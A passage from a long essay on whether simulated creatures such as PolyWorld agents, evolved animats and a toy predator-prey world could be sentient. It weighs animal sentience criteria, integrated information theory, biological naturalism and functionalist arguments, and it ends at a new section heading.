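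Nothing in this formula represents food, injury or success. A connection changes the same way whether the agent is feeding or under attack, if the two neurons it links are equally active in both cases. Energy can affect learning because it is one of the inputs, but the learning rule doesn't treat a gain of energy as good or a loss as bad.

An agent inherits a plan for its neural network but none of its parents' memories. Its genes specify how many groups of neurons it has, how densely they connect and how fast each set of connections learns. The connection strengths start random, and the program feeds the network visual noise for a while before the agent is born. Other genes set the agent's size, strength, top speed and lifespan.

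Every action uses energy, and so does having a larger network. An agent can eat when it overlaps with food and its eating neuron is active enough. Two overlapping agents can have offspring if both agents' mating neurons are active enough, and the offspring inherits a mixture of their genes with some mutations. In a fight, only the attacker's fighting neuron has to be active, and the harm depends on how active it is and on the attacker's size, strength and energy.

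Each agent has two stores of energy. An attack reduces only the victim's "health-energy", and the victim dies if that reaches zero. Its body then becomes food worth whatever remains in the other store, so killing an agent can provide a large meal. Agents can also see some signs of what others are about to do, because an active fighting neuron makes an agent redder and an active mating neuron makes it bluer.

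Yaeger's larger runs had more than 300 agents, each with up to about 200 neurons. The nematode *C. elegans* has 302, so by neuron count alone, the agents would be closer to a worm than to an insect.

### What PolyWorld's agents did

Some successful populations used very simple strategies that did not require vision. Yaeger's "frenetic joggers" ran straight ahead at full speed while constantly trying to eat and mate. In a world with deadly edges, "dervishes" survived by turning rapidly, which kept them away from the edges but still brought them into contact with food and one another.

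In other runs, agents slowed down when they reached food, or sped up or fought back when attacked. The most sophisticated agents circled food and followed other agents, though Yaeger had seen this in only one simulation when he wrote his paper. He had supplied the neurons for moving and fighting, but no rules for when to use them.

Some agents lived partly by eating their young. In early versions, parents didn't have to give their offspring any of their own energy, so every birth added energy to the world, and an agent could gain by killing and eating its young. In the example world, by contrast, a prey animal that gave 6 of its 12 units of energy to its young and then ate it would only get back to 12.

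Yaeger called these populations "indolent cannibals". They stayed close to their parents and offspring, and mated with, fought, killed and ate one another. The behaviour became much rarer after he made parents give their offspring energy from their own supply. Virgil Griffith of Caltech described eating offspring as "an immensely successful solution of exploiting a bug", according to NASW, the American association of science writers. But Yaeger found that similar colonies still emerged when dead agents left no food. He concluded that the colonies' main advantage was having mates nearby.

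Griffith also said that evolution could produce "conscious critters". This claim relied on integrated information theory, which links consciousness to how tightly a system's parts work together. The cannibalism is weak evidence about whether the agents have feelings. No input identifies an agent's own offspring, so an agent that ate them wasn't overriding any parental concern.

### Tests designed for crabs and octopuses

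*Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021) assessed whether British animal welfare law should cover octopuses, crabs and their relatives. These animals' brains are so different from ours that researchers can't simply look for the same structures, so the review applied eight criteria for sentience to more than 300 scientific studies.

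The criteria concern pain and similar states. They improve on an older list that included responding to a painful stimulus much as a human would. Birch and colleagues object that we start to pull our hand away from a hot stove before we feel any pain, so a similar reflex in an animal wouldn't be convincing evidence of pain. They wanted behaviour that goes beyond reflexes and requires an animal to combine different kinds of information.

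The table shows how confident they are that octopuses and true crabs meet each criterion, and how a PolyWorld agent and a prey animal in the example world compare.

| Criterion | Octopuses | True crabs | PolyWorld agent | Prey in the example world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptors for harmful stimuli | Very high | High | Partly: attacks lower its energy input, but so does ordinary activity | No |
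| Brain regions that combine information from different senses | Very high | Very high | Yes, if simulated neurons count and its wiring brings vision and energy together | No |
| Pathways from those receptors to those regions | High | Low | Possible: depends on how its wiring evolved | No |
| Painkillers or the animal's own brain chemicals change its response to harm | High | Very high | No: the simulation has no such chemicals | No |
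| Weighing harm against reward | Medium | Low | Unknown: Yaeger reports no test | No: it goes to the nearest grass whatever the danger |
| Flexible protection of an injured part, such as tending a wound | Very high | Very high | No: it can flee or fight back, but its injuries have no location | No |
| Learning to associate harm with something else, or new ways to avoid it | Very high | High | Unknown: its connections change, but Yaeger reports no test | No: it learns nothing |
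| Valuing painkillers when injured | High | Very low | No: there are none | No |

No single criterion is conclusive evidence of sentience. Birch and colleagues count high confidence that an animal meets three criteria as substantial evidence, five as strong evidence, and seven as very strong evidence. Octopuses reach seven and true crabs five.

A low rating for an animal means that there is little evidence, not that the animal fails. In an update of the review, Schnell and her colleagues found that nautiluses meet only one criterion, but attributed this to a lack of research on them. They were not confident that any group of animals had failed any criterion. We can be confident that the prey in the example world fail all eight, because we can read their rules. Someone who thinks sentience comes in very small degrees, as the writer Brian Tomasik does, could still deny that the prey's sentience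 is exactly zero.

The PolyWorld agent is harder to score. If we count simulated neurons and treat falling energy as a signal of harm, a suitably wired agent meets the first three criteria. If experiments also showed that it weighed harm against reward and learned to associate harm with something else, it would meet five, as many as a true crab. We would still need to know whether meeting the criteria is as strong evidence of sentience in a program as it is in an animal.

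### Unlimited associative learning

The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose a more demanding test of learning in *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019). They argue that the evolution of "unlimited associative learning" marks the point by which some animals had become at least minimally conscious. An animal with this ability can learn about new combinations of features, link events separated in time, build new associations on earlier ones, and change its behaviour when the value of something changes.

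In PolyWorld, an agent might learn that a red agent near a wall is dangerous, though neither is dangerous alone. It would have to learn this even if attacks came several steps after it saw the red agent. It might then learn to avoid whatever usually appeared before a red agent near a wall, and to stop avoiding red agents there if they became harmless.

The example world's prey clearly fail, since nothing they encounter changes how they respond later. No one knows whether any PolyWorld agent would pass. PolyWorld's learning rule only connects activity in one step with activity in the next, so an agent could learn across a longer gap only if loops in its network kept a trace of the earlier event. Yaeger hoped that someone would put an agent in a maze and test it for ordinary conditioning, such as learning that one stimulus predicts another.

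He was optimistic because A. Harry Klopf had demonstrated more than fifteen features of classical conditioning in a model of a single neuron. But if one simulated neuron can reproduce so many of these features, simple associative learning is weak evidence of feeling in a program. A single neuron wouldn't have the richer abilities that Ginsburg and Jablonka describe, but a programmer could try to build those into a program too.

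### When a marker takes a few lines of code

In an animal, weighing harm against reward suggests that the brain can compare very different things on a common scale. We could give the prey in the example world the same ability with a few extra rules:

1. Hunger is 10 minus the animal's energy.
2. Danger is 5 if there is a predator within 3 squares of the grass, and otherwise 0.
3. The animal goes to the grass only if hunger is greater than danger.

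A prey animal with 3 units of energy now has a hunger of 7, so it risks going to grass near a predator, while one with 8 units has a hunger of 2 and stays away. Boden mentions an earlier example, a program Doran described in 1968 in which a simulated rat had to choose between seeking warmth and seeking food.

The criteria about painkillers are just as easy to meet. We could give each animal an injury number that slows it down, add a herb that reduces the effect for ten steps, and write a rule that sends injured animals to the herb before they look for grass. In her foreword to the 2021 review, the psychologist Nicola Clayton says that valuing painkillers when injured seems convincing evidence on its own. It wouldn't be convincing here, because we know exactly why the animals seek out the herb, and the explanation doesn't involve pain.

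A marker is evidence of sentience only if sentient animals are more likely to have it than non-sentient ones. Suppose we initially give a kind of simulated animal a 1 per cent chance of being sentient, and that evolution would produce a certain marker in 80 per cent of sentient populations and 40 per cent of non-sentient ones. Finding the marker would then raise the chance of sentience to about 2 per cent. But if a programmer put the marker there deliberately, it would be present whether or not the animals were sentient, so finding it would leave the chance at 1 per cent.

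A functionalist might object that the trade-off could be part of what feeling consists of, not just a sign of it, so writing one into the prey might bring them slightly closer to having feelings. That is possible, but then it matters how the prey make the trade-off, and a rule that compares two numbers, as a thermostat does, is very little to build a feeling from.

Andrews and Birch discuss a robot rat that passes all the tests a real rat passes. According to York University's news site, YFile (2023), they don't think we could simply conclude that the robot is sentient. The inference might work if the robot copied a rat's brain neuron by neuron.

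Birch thinks the difficulty is even greater for language models such as the one behind ChatGPT. In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI*, he says that when a mouse's behaviour suggests sentience, the best explanation is that the mouse is sentient, because we don't have to worry that it is using knowledge of what people find persuasive. A language model learns from vast amounts of human writing, which may contain everything it needs to seem sentient. Birch calls this the gaming problem. In Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI*, he compares it to a company using its knowledge of what makes products look environmentally friendly to make its own seem greener than they are.

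The prey in the example world have no information about people, so they can't game our tests in this way. But a programmer who has read the criteria can give the prey behaviour that meets them, so that behaviour is no more informative about whether the prey are sentient.

### Are evolved markers better evidence?

Resch could reply that his bots' behaviour evolved, which is a good answer to the charge that a programmer put the markers there. PolyWorld's agents sped up under attack because agents that did so survived or reproduced better, not because Yaeger had written a rule for fleeing. Their behaviour is therefore better evidence of sentience than the same behaviour in the modified prey.

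But evolution can also produce useful behaviour without any feeling. An agent would speed up under attack if its network made it move faster whenever its energy fell. We could check for this by lowering its energy with no attacker nearby. If the agent sped up just as much, it would be responding to the loss of energy and not to attacks in particular, so it wouldn't be showing fear of them. Yaeger suspected that the agents needed only an attraction to bright or moving objects to follow one another, and said that someone should analyse their networks to find out.

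Animals also evolved, and simple mechanisms explain some of their behaviour, but the case for their sentience is stronger because they are related to us. In Undark's *The Ethical Puzzle of Sentient AI* (2023), Birch says it is reasonable to infer feelings from behaviour in animals that evolved as we did and have nervous systems quite like ours. This inference is weaker for crabs than for mice, but crabs have real neurons and share distant ancestors with us. PolyWorld's agents have neither, so a marker of sentience that evolves in them should count for less than the same marker in a crab.

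Hansen and a co-author add that researchers identified these markers in living things, where some help the organism maintain itself. They argue it is unclear whether such a marker is as reliable in an artificial system that doesn't maintain itself. A crab that guards a wound protects tissue its body has to repair, whereas a PolyWorld agent that flees only keeps a number above zero.

The designer still has some influence over behaviour that evolves. Yaeger chose to make energy an input and to give fighting its own neuron. Until a population could sustain itself, PolyWorld could also breed from the agents that scored best for eating, mating, moving and surviving. Fleeing is much less designed than the three rules we added to the example world, but more designed than a crab's behaviour.

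### Indicators from theories of consciousness

Since behaviour can mislead, Birch recommends looking for deeper features of how a system processes information. He took this approach with Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and sixteen other researchers in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which draws fourteen indicators from scientific theories of consciousness. The more indicators a system has, the better a candidate it is for consciousness. The researchers assume, as a working hypothesis, that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness. Many of them set out the method again in 2025.

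These indicators are for any kind of experience, so a system could have them without feeling pleasure or pain. Here is roughly how a PolyWorld agent does on the main groups of indicators.

| Source of the indicators | What they look for | PolyWorld agent |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing theory | Perception that feeds back into itself and forms an organised scene | Partly: its network can contain loops, but nothing suggests that it forms a scene |
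| Global workspace theory | Specialised systems that share information through a workspace of limited capacity | Not built in; unknown whether it could evolve |
| Higher-order theories | Monitoring of which perceptions are reliable | Not built in; unknown whether it could evolve |
| Attention schema theory | A model of the system's own attention | None known, though it can narrow its field of view |
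| Predictive processing | Predicting inputs and correcting the errors | Not built in; unknown whether it could evolve |
| Agency | Learning from feedback to pursue goals, and balancing competing goals | Doubtful: its learning rule has no measure of success |
| Embodiment | A model of how its own actions change what it perceives | Unknown |

The prey in the example world have none of these features. PolyWorld's agents have at most a few, and we would have to examine their networks to say more. Those networks have 200 neurons or fewer, which leaves little room for a workspace and several specialised systems that share it.

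Looking inside a system makes it harder to fake a marker by copying behaviour, but a programmer can also build in the internal indicators. Whether doing so would create any experience depends on whether the working hypothesis is true. The indicators still give the parity argument a clearer standard than whether two things both have something called a brain. By that standard, no one has shown that PolyWorld's agents resemble insects in the relevant ways.

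### Why simulated creatures seem to have feelings

Many people who watch simulated creatures find it hard to believe that nothing is going on inside them. In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved creatures made of hinged blocks that learned to swim, crawl towards a light and compete for a cube. In *The Power of Simulation*, Hayles recalls marvelling at their "adaptability, cleverness, and determination" as she watched them on video. She says audiences typically cheer the winners, urge on the losers and laugh at the clumsy ones, even when they know they are watching a computer program.

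Hayles thinks this happens because we understand events by turning them into stories about what someone wants. She describes a study by Joan Lucariello in which young children heard about a girl who cried when she saw her birthday cake and poured water over the candles. The children made up reasons, for example that her mother wouldn't let her wear the dress she wanted. Adults supply motives in much the same way when they watch blocks jostle over a cube.

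She doesn't think that seeing desires in the creatures is simply a mistake. Sims had intentions, and they affected almost everything about the creatures. He chose what counted as success, encouraged "interesting" results and decided which creatures to show. For example, some creatures evolved to be tall enough to win by falling on the cube, so he made tall creatures start further away.

This explains why the creatures look as if they have goals. But the goals Hayles identifies belong to Sims, just as a mousetrap's purpose belongs to the person who set it. Nothing in her account is evidence that the blocks want the cube or mind losing it. Her account also shows how evolved behaviour can mislead: if a designer keeps the creatures that look most interesting, the survivors will tend to look lively and determined whether or not they feel anything.

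Yaeger, by contrast, thought it was much harder to read human qualities into organisms in a machine than into natural ones, which would free researchers from some of their prejudices. Yet he described an active fighting neuron as a "desire to fight" and called some of his agents indolent. How audiences responded to Sims's video and to Wa-Tor also suggests that he underestimated how readily people see human qualities in simulated organisms.

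In a 2022 experiment, *On the Mutual Influence of Human and Artificial Life*, Furlan, Medvet and colleagues studied how people treat simulated creatures they have power over. They created a world of colourful worms that seek food. Each worm has a body of linked segments with waving flagella, a store of energy, and a neural network with 40 inputs, 10 neurons in the middle and 3 outputs for moving ahead, left or right. One input registers whether a webcam detects a human face. The researchers gave the worms flagella partly to make them look familiar and lifelike.

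The researchers asked 36 unpaid volunteers, aged 18 to 57, to interact with the worms for five minutes each. Everyone started with the same saved population, which had already evolved for 100,000 steps. The volunteers could click the mouse to place food or kill a worm, or they could do nothing. Before the session, they said whether they believed that artificial life exists and that artificial creatures can suffer, and how they planned to treat the creatures. Afterwards, they rated their involvement and their behaviour, said whether they thought they had hurt the worms, and explained any killings.

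Nobody planned to treat the worms badly, and more than 70 per cent of each person's actions were good, meaning they fed worms rather than killed them. People who believed in artificial life tended to feel more involved. Those who thought artificial creatures could suffer tended to feed more and kill less. Surprisingly, people who behaved better were also more likely to think they had hurt the worms. People usually killed worms out of curiosity, by mistake or to remove those with traits they disliked. Furlan and colleagues found this last reason disturbing.

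These patterns are tentative because the study had only 36 people and reported no statistical tests of the differences. Like the reactions to Wa-Tor, they are evidence only about people. The volunteers said whether artificial creatures could suffer before they met the worms, so they can't have based their answers on anything the worms did.

In separate runs without volunteers, the researchers let the worms evolve for about 2.4 million steps. The worms began to live longer, but the researchers couldn't tell whether they had learned to hunt for food or were wandering into it. The worms in the five-minute sessions had evolved for far less time, so some volunteers may have worried about the suffering of creatures that couldn't look for food.

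The way a simulation is displayed can also make people care too little. If Furlan and colleagues had shown the same worms as rows of changing numbers, the volunteers would probably have felt less sympathy for them, even though the program would have been doing the same thing.

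## The case that experience needs a living body or a particular physical structure

A simulated animal could show every sign of sentience that researchers look for in crabs and still feel nothing, if feeling requires something that programs lack. Some philosophers and scientists think it requires life. According to integrated information theory, it requires a certain kind of physical structure, living or not. Both views imply that the animals in ordinary simulations feel nothing, but the views differ on other machines.

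The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends the view that experience needs a living body, and Giulio Tononi devised the theory behind the view that it needs a particular physical structure. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) cites a 2026 comment in *Nature* in which Seth, Tononi and the philosopher Ned Block argue that AI is not conscious and may never be.

### Concern for one's own survival

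Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote that an organism "has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence". Jonas thought that this need to maintain itself gives an organism a concern for its own continued existence. He believed that mind requires life, and that every living thing, even the simplest, has a trace of inner life.

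The philosopher Evan Thompson combined Jonas's idea with autopoiesis. He thinks that a bacterium swimming towards sugar treats the sugar as food because of what the bacterium needs to stay alive, and that every living thing has a mind in this broad sense. But he accepts that responding to what is good for you isn't the same as feeling that it is good, and on his view nobody has shown that being alive is sufficient for experience.

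The prey in the example world do nothing to maintain their records, so they don't have to keep going in order to exist. A prey animal with 1 unit of energy also heads for grass exactly as one with 9 does. If feeling grows out of an organism's concern for its survival, these animals have no such concern and so no basis for feeling.

Boden is sceptical of this approach. She observes that people often assume life is necessary for mind but rarely argue for it, and that even writers who insist on the connection have mostly asserted it without justification. Jonas's view seems open to this criticism. An oak also has to keep itself alive, and most people don't conclude that it feels anything when it is cut down.

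Evolution might supply the missing argument. Some philosophers think that a mental state is about something because of its evolutionary history, so that a frog's brain state is about flies because it helped the frog's ancestors catch them. If so, minds need evolution, and perhaps therefore life. Boden replies that the self-organisation involved in life may not have to include evolution, and that even if it does, showing that life is strictly necessary for mind takes a further step. That step looks doubtful because Tierra's programs have an evolutionary history, and so would meet the condition even if they aren't alive.

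### From metabolism to experience

In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, Godfrey-Smith tries to explain in stages how physical processes produce living activity, how living activity leads to simple and then more complex cognition, and how cognition in a metabolising body leads to experience. Life isn't sufficient for experience on this account, because an organism also needs the right kind of cognition. It is less clear whether life is necessary. An explanation of how experience arises in animals wouldn't show that it couldn't arise in some other way, just as an explanation of how burning wood gives off light doesn't show that only burning things can.

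Rosenberg (2018), in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, argues that all three stages of the explanation fail, largely because of the nature of metabolism and how it divides into modules. If Godfrey-Smith is right, though, the prey do not satisfy the first stage, because they have no living activity from which cognition could develop. Their cognition consists of a rule for choosing the next square.

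### Feeling as the regulation of a body

Seth makes a more detailed case. He defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. Life is therefore necessary but not sufficient. His argument has four main steps:

1. The brain perceives by predicting its sensory signals and correcting its predictions when they are wrong. What we experience is its best guess about what causes the signals.
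2. The brain also predicts signals from inside the body, mainly to control the body and not to find out about it. For example, our blood pressure rises briefly when we stand up, which stops us from fainting.
3. Emotions and moods come from this kind of prediction. They feel good or bad because they concern how well the body is doing.
4. The work of staying alive continues down to single cells. Some neurons seem to fire partly to prevent damaging chemicals from building up inside them, so we can't neatly separate what a neuron computes from what keeps it alive.

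We could add a simple version of the second step to the example world. Each prey animal would expect to have 8 units of energy, and the further it fell below 8, the more risks it would take to reach grass. Seth would call this a simulation of regulation, because the animal has no body whose condition the energy number could describe. He compares such simulations to a simulated rainstorm, which doesn't make the computer wet.

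Someone could object that a simulated storm might feel wet to a simulated animal caught in it. Seth replies that this assumes computation is enough for experience, which is the point in dispute. He is right, but the comparison with rain doesn't show that computation isn't enough, because feeling might be more like addition, and simulating addition produces real sums.

Several respondents to Seth ask why life in particular should matter. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. Seth himself allows that a robot could really need energy and an intact structure, and so could really regulate itself without producing its own parts. Grey Walter's robot tortoises already regulated their battery charge in a simple way. If regulation is what matters for feeling, a robot might feel something without being alive.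 If feeling also requires a thing to make its own parts, Seth needs to explain what that adds. The fourth step of his argument starts to do so, but it shows only that regulation and self-production are closely linked in animals, not that feeling needs both.

*Diverse Intelligence*, another reply, argues that research on very simple systems and on hybrids of evolved and engineered materials makes it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness could be made of. Seth doesn't claim that consciousness requires carbon. Schwitzgebel argues in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* that anyone who accepts some differences in material but rules out others has to explain why the ones they rule out matter.

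Seth admits that his case is inconclusive and may be entirely wrong. He also doesn't say what separates conscious living things from other living things. But his reasons concern life that regulates a body and maintains itself. Tierra's programs have no body to regulate and do almost nothing to maintain themselves, so Seth's argument would count against their having feelings even if Ray is right that evolution makes them alive.

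### What Φ measures

Integrated information theory starts from experience. Seeing a black draughts piece instead of a white one rules out an alternative, so experience carries information, and we experience a scene as a whole and not as separate fragments. Tononi concluded that a conscious system must have parts that affect one another in specific ways and that can't be separated without losing something. The theory's measure of this is Φ, the Greek letter phi. Its formula has changed several times, but roughly, we calculate it like this:

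1. Take a set of connected parts in some state, and work out what that state implies about the set's previous and next states.
2. Divide the set in two and replace the signals going from one side to the other with random noise. Work out the implications again and measure how much they have changed.
3. Do this for every possible division, in both directions, and find the one that makes the least difference. That difference, with some adjustments, is Φ.
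4. Compare overlapping sets of parts. According to the theory, only the set with the highest Φ is conscious, and its Φ is its level of consciousness.

Suppose two switches each copy the other's last position at every step. If A is on and B is off, then A will be off and B will be on at the next step. If we replace the signal from A to B with noise, we can no longer predict B, and if we replace the signal from B to A, we can no longer predict A. Every way of dividing the system makes a switch unpredictable, so Φ is above 0.

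Now suppose that B still copies A, but A copies a sensor outside the pair. No signal goes from B to A, so replacing the signals in that direction changes nothing, and Φ is 0. For the same reason, Φ is 0 in any network without feedback, where signals only go forwards, however large and capable the network is.

Calculating Φ soon becomes impractical as a network grows. One version of the measure allows divisions into any number of groups, and a network of just 10 parts can be divided in 115,975 ways. Nobody can calculate Φ exactly for a nematode worm's neurons, let alone for a human brain, but simulated organisms can have networks small enough to measure.

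### The evolved animats

Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011), in *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats*, evolved simulated organisms, or animats, that had to get through a maze of walls with one door each. In each doorway, a sensor indicated whether the next door was to the right, but the signal vanished when the animat moved on, so the animat had to remember the direction. Each animat had six sensors, four internal units and two motor units. The researchers ran 64 populations of 300 animats for 50,000 generations, starting with random networks.

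The best animat reached 88 per cent of the maximum score. A hand-written controller reached only 93 per cent, because the researchers made every controller act slightly at random. When they ranked the 64 runs by final score and by integrated information, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.937, where 1 would mean they were identical. None of the other measures they tried correlated as strongly with final score.

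However, the runs fell into two fairly distinct groups, depending on whether the animats had evolved to use the doorway signal, and this may explain part of the correlation. The most integrated part of an animat's network was small and usually contained only sensors and motor units. Edlund and colleagues wrote that researchers would have to test Φ on more complex networks to find out how useful it is as a measure of brain complexity, let alone of consciousness.

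In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (2014), Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues used a newer version of Φ and a game in which animats had to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others. Each animat had two sensors, up to four internal units and two motor units. For each of four tasks, they evolved 50 populations of 100 animats for 60,000 generations and traced the ancestry of one animat from the end of each run. The last column of the table gives the average correlation between Φ and the score within a line of descent.

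| Task | Sizes to catch | Sizes to avoid | Average final score | Correlation of Φ with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 94.2% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 94.0% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 82.9% | 0.27 |
| 4 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 79.5% | 0.50 |

Only a block of size 3 or more can cover both sensors. In the first task, an animat can therefore tell the two sizes apart from a single sensor reading, and needs memory only to work out which way a block is moving. In the fourth task, it must combine information from at least three time steps.

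Φ rose with the score on average, but animats could get a perfect score on the first task with a Φ of 0. Thirteen lines of descent reached a perfect score, and seven of them ended with a Φ of 0. In one of the seven, Φ rose above 0 and later fell back to 0, and the score jumped when it fell. In the fourth task, all eight lines that scored above 90 per cent had a Φ above 0. Albantakis and Tononi (2015) explain in *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change* that an integrated network can fit more mechanisms into the same number of units and connections. That advantage matters a lot when an animat has only four internal units, and might matter less if it had hundreds.

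Other animats have evolved in groups. According to *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats*, their Φ was significantly lower when their success didn't depend on interacting with one another. A world with predators and prey might therefore favour integration too, provided the animals had networks that could evolve.

### Why a simulated network's Φ doesn't belong to the computer

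Albantakis, Tononi and Christof Koch, who all worked on the experiment, also worked on a later study that implies the best animat in the fourth task had no consciousness. That animat had an average Φ of 1.13, which might seem to indicate a little consciousness if Φ is the level of consciousness.

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, analysed pairs of small systems made of units that are either on or off. One system in each pair was a basic computer running a stored program that simulated the other exactly. They found that, according to integrated information theory, two systems can do the same thing without having the same experience, and that this is true whatever the simulated system does. A digital computer could therefore simulate a person's behaviour, and possibly even the neurons in their brain, without having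 the person's experience.

Counting circuits show how this is possible. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes three circuits, each with three on-off units, that produce an output after every eighth input. The circuits go through matching sequences of states, but their units are connected differently, and one circuit has a Φ of 0 as a whole because it splits into two smaller systems.

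Physical connections matter in the theory because it defines consciousness as something a system has in itself, whatever an observer uses the system for. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Koch compare consciousness to mass. A computer that simulates a giant star doesn't bend space around it as the star would. They suspect that such a computer, even when simulating a brain, would break up into many tiny systems with a low Φ rather than form one large system with a high Φ, because each of its circuits connects directly to only a few others.

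The researchers calculated each animat's Φ from its wiring diagram, as if every unit were a physical thing acting on the others. But when the computer ran the animat, its processor read the units' values from memory, calculated the new ones and wrote them back, so the units never acted on one another directly. The figure of 1.13 is the Φ of a machine that someone could build from the diagram, much as a simulated star's mass is the mass of a star that could exist. *Consciousness*, in its published version, accordingly calls the animats' values "(simulated) integrated information".

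If the theory is true, someone who built the animat from a few physical switches, connected as in the diagram, would create a tiny amount of consciousness. A perfect simulation of a human brain on an ordinary computer would create no human experience. The prey in the example world have no network that someone could build from switches, and giving them one wouldn't make them conscious as long as they ran on the same computer. Some of the computer's circuits might have a minimal experience, but it would belong to those circuits and not to the prey.

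Seth notes that if integrated information theory is right, there is nothing special about life. A machine with the right physical connections could then have experience, which the view that experience needs a living body rules out. Functionalism disagrees with both views because it holds that simulating a brain could be enough to produce experience.

| Case | Biological naturalism | Integrated information theory | Functionalism |
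|---|---|---|---|
| Prey in the example world | Not conscious | Not conscious | Depends on how little organisation is enough |
| Accurate simulation of a conscious animal's brain on an ordinary computer | Not conscious | Doesn't have the animal's experience | Conscious |
| Physical copy of that brain's network in electronic parts | Not conscious unless the machine is alive in some relevant sense | Conscious | Conscious |

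### Replacing neurons one by one

The best-known functionalist reply to such views is to imagine replacing a person's neurons with silicon parts, one at a time. Each part responds to every input exactly as the neuron it replaced did. The person's behaviour therefore never changes, and at the end she still says that coffee smells good. If she no longer has any experience, it must have faded away or suddenly vanished without her noticing or mentioning it. Chalmers and others find this hard to believe, and conclude that silicon can support experience.

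Block objects that the argument begs the question. If experience does depend on what neurons are made of, it would change during the replacement, and the person might not notice, because her experience can change without her experiencing the change. This seems right, but Block's position is still uncomfortable because it implies that, by the end, she would be sincerely wrong about whether she could smell anything.

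Godfrey-Smith and the philosopher Rosa Cao doubt that the replacement is possible. Godfrey-Smith argues that silicon parts would work differently inside, because metabolism, electromagnetic fields and exact timing all affect what neurons do, and that these differences would show up in behaviour. Cao gives the example of nitric oxide, which carries signals in the brain and passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon replacement would have to detect it in an impracticable number of places. If the person's behaviour would change, we lose the reason for thinking that her experience would stay the same. A functionalist can answer that an engineering problem doesn't show that a perfect replacement would lack experience. Seth thinks we can learn little about the actual world by imagining things we have good reason to think can't happen in it.

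In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Murray Shanahan argues against integrated information theory by imagining that a person's neurons are gradually replaced with silicon parts. The theory's defenders could accept that she remains conscious if the parts affect one another just as the neurons did. But at a further stage, one ordinary computer could calculate what all the parts would do and send the results to her muscles. According to the theory, she would then no longer smell coffee, even though she would still talk about its smell.

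Even if the replacement argument works, it gives little reason to think the simulated prey have experiences. It shows at most that experience survives in a system that preserves everything a conscious brain does, and no series of such replacements could turn a hare into the four numbers that represent a prey animal in the simulation.

### Criticisms of integrated information theory

The "unfolding argument" of 2019, a more technical objection, has become one of the main scientific criticisms of the theory. Suppose a network of 10 units with feedback runs for 100 steps. We can imitate it with a network of 1,000 units in which signals only go forwards, by using a fresh copy of the 10 units for each step. Both networks give the same output for any input, but the second has a Φ of 0. If the first were a person's brain, the second would produce all the same reports about what that person could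 see.

Scientists learn about other people's experience mainly from what they say and do. No experiment that relies on such evidence could show that the first network is conscious and the second is not, so critics conclude that the theory is either false or untestable. Its defenders can reply that we test it on human brains, where we have reason to trust people's reports, and then apply it elsewhere. That is reasonable, but it means the theory's conclusions about computers are extrapolations that nobody can check in the usual way.

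This criticism doesn't clearly favor functionalism. Hoel (2025) argues in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* that many theories based on function also fail to be both falsifiable and non-trivial.

Other critics object to what the theory implies. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) points out that the theory must ascribe experience to systems that seem unconscious. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calculated that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would have a higher Φ than a human brain, though it would do nothing anyone would call intelligent. Tononi accepted the result, as someone already convinced of the theory can, but most people will take it as a reason to doubt that Φ measures consciousness.

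It is also unclear whether every physical system has a definite Φ. *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined* (2019) argues that some do not, which would be a serious problem because Φ is supposed to be as fundamental as mass or charge. The problem doesn't arise for the animats, because their designers specified exactly what the units were and when they changed, but a real chip or brain has no such specification.

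### What evidence could help?

Seth suggests measuring how far we can separate what a brain does from its chemistry. Suppose we knew which of its neurons were firing. If also knowing about their metabolism didn't help us predict what the brain would do next, we could describe its activity without mentioning metabolism, and functionalism would look more plausible. If it helped a great deal, Godfrey-Smith and Cao would have a stronger case. In the example world, measuring the computer's voltages wouldn't help someone predict what the prey will do if they already know the rules, the random numbers and the records.

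The biochemist Nick Lane proposes that anaesthetics work by disrupting mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food. If he is right, consciousness in animals depends closely on metabolism. But a functionalist could say that anaesthetics merely cut off the neurons' energy, as unplugging a computer stops a program.

Researchers have tested integrated information theory against global workspace theory by recording activity in human brains. According to Scientific American, both theories were developed to explain humans and closely related animals, but they lead to opposite conclusions about artefacts. A theory's success in human brains wouldn't settle which conclusion is right. Every human brain is alive, has feedback and performs the functions that functionalists care about, so it is hard to tell from brain recordings which of these properties are necessary for experience.

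A patient with a silicon implant in place of some visual neurons would be a better test, because the implant could perform the neurons' function without their tissue. If the implant worked only when it reproduced the neurons' chemistry, that would support Godfrey-Smith and Cao. If a simple chip worked and the patient reported seeing normally, that would support functionalism, though Block could still say that part of the patient's experience had disappeared without the patient noticing.

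## The case that simulated animals have a trace of sentience and some moral weight

Functionalists think experience depends on how a thing is organised, which leaves open how little organisation is enough. In *Do Video-Game Characters Matter Morally?*, Brian Tomasik argues that very little is enough for a trace of sentience, and that even the characters in today's games matter morally to a tiny degree. In 2009, when a friend suggested something similar about short computer scripts, he had thought it was crazy.

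### From animals to game characters

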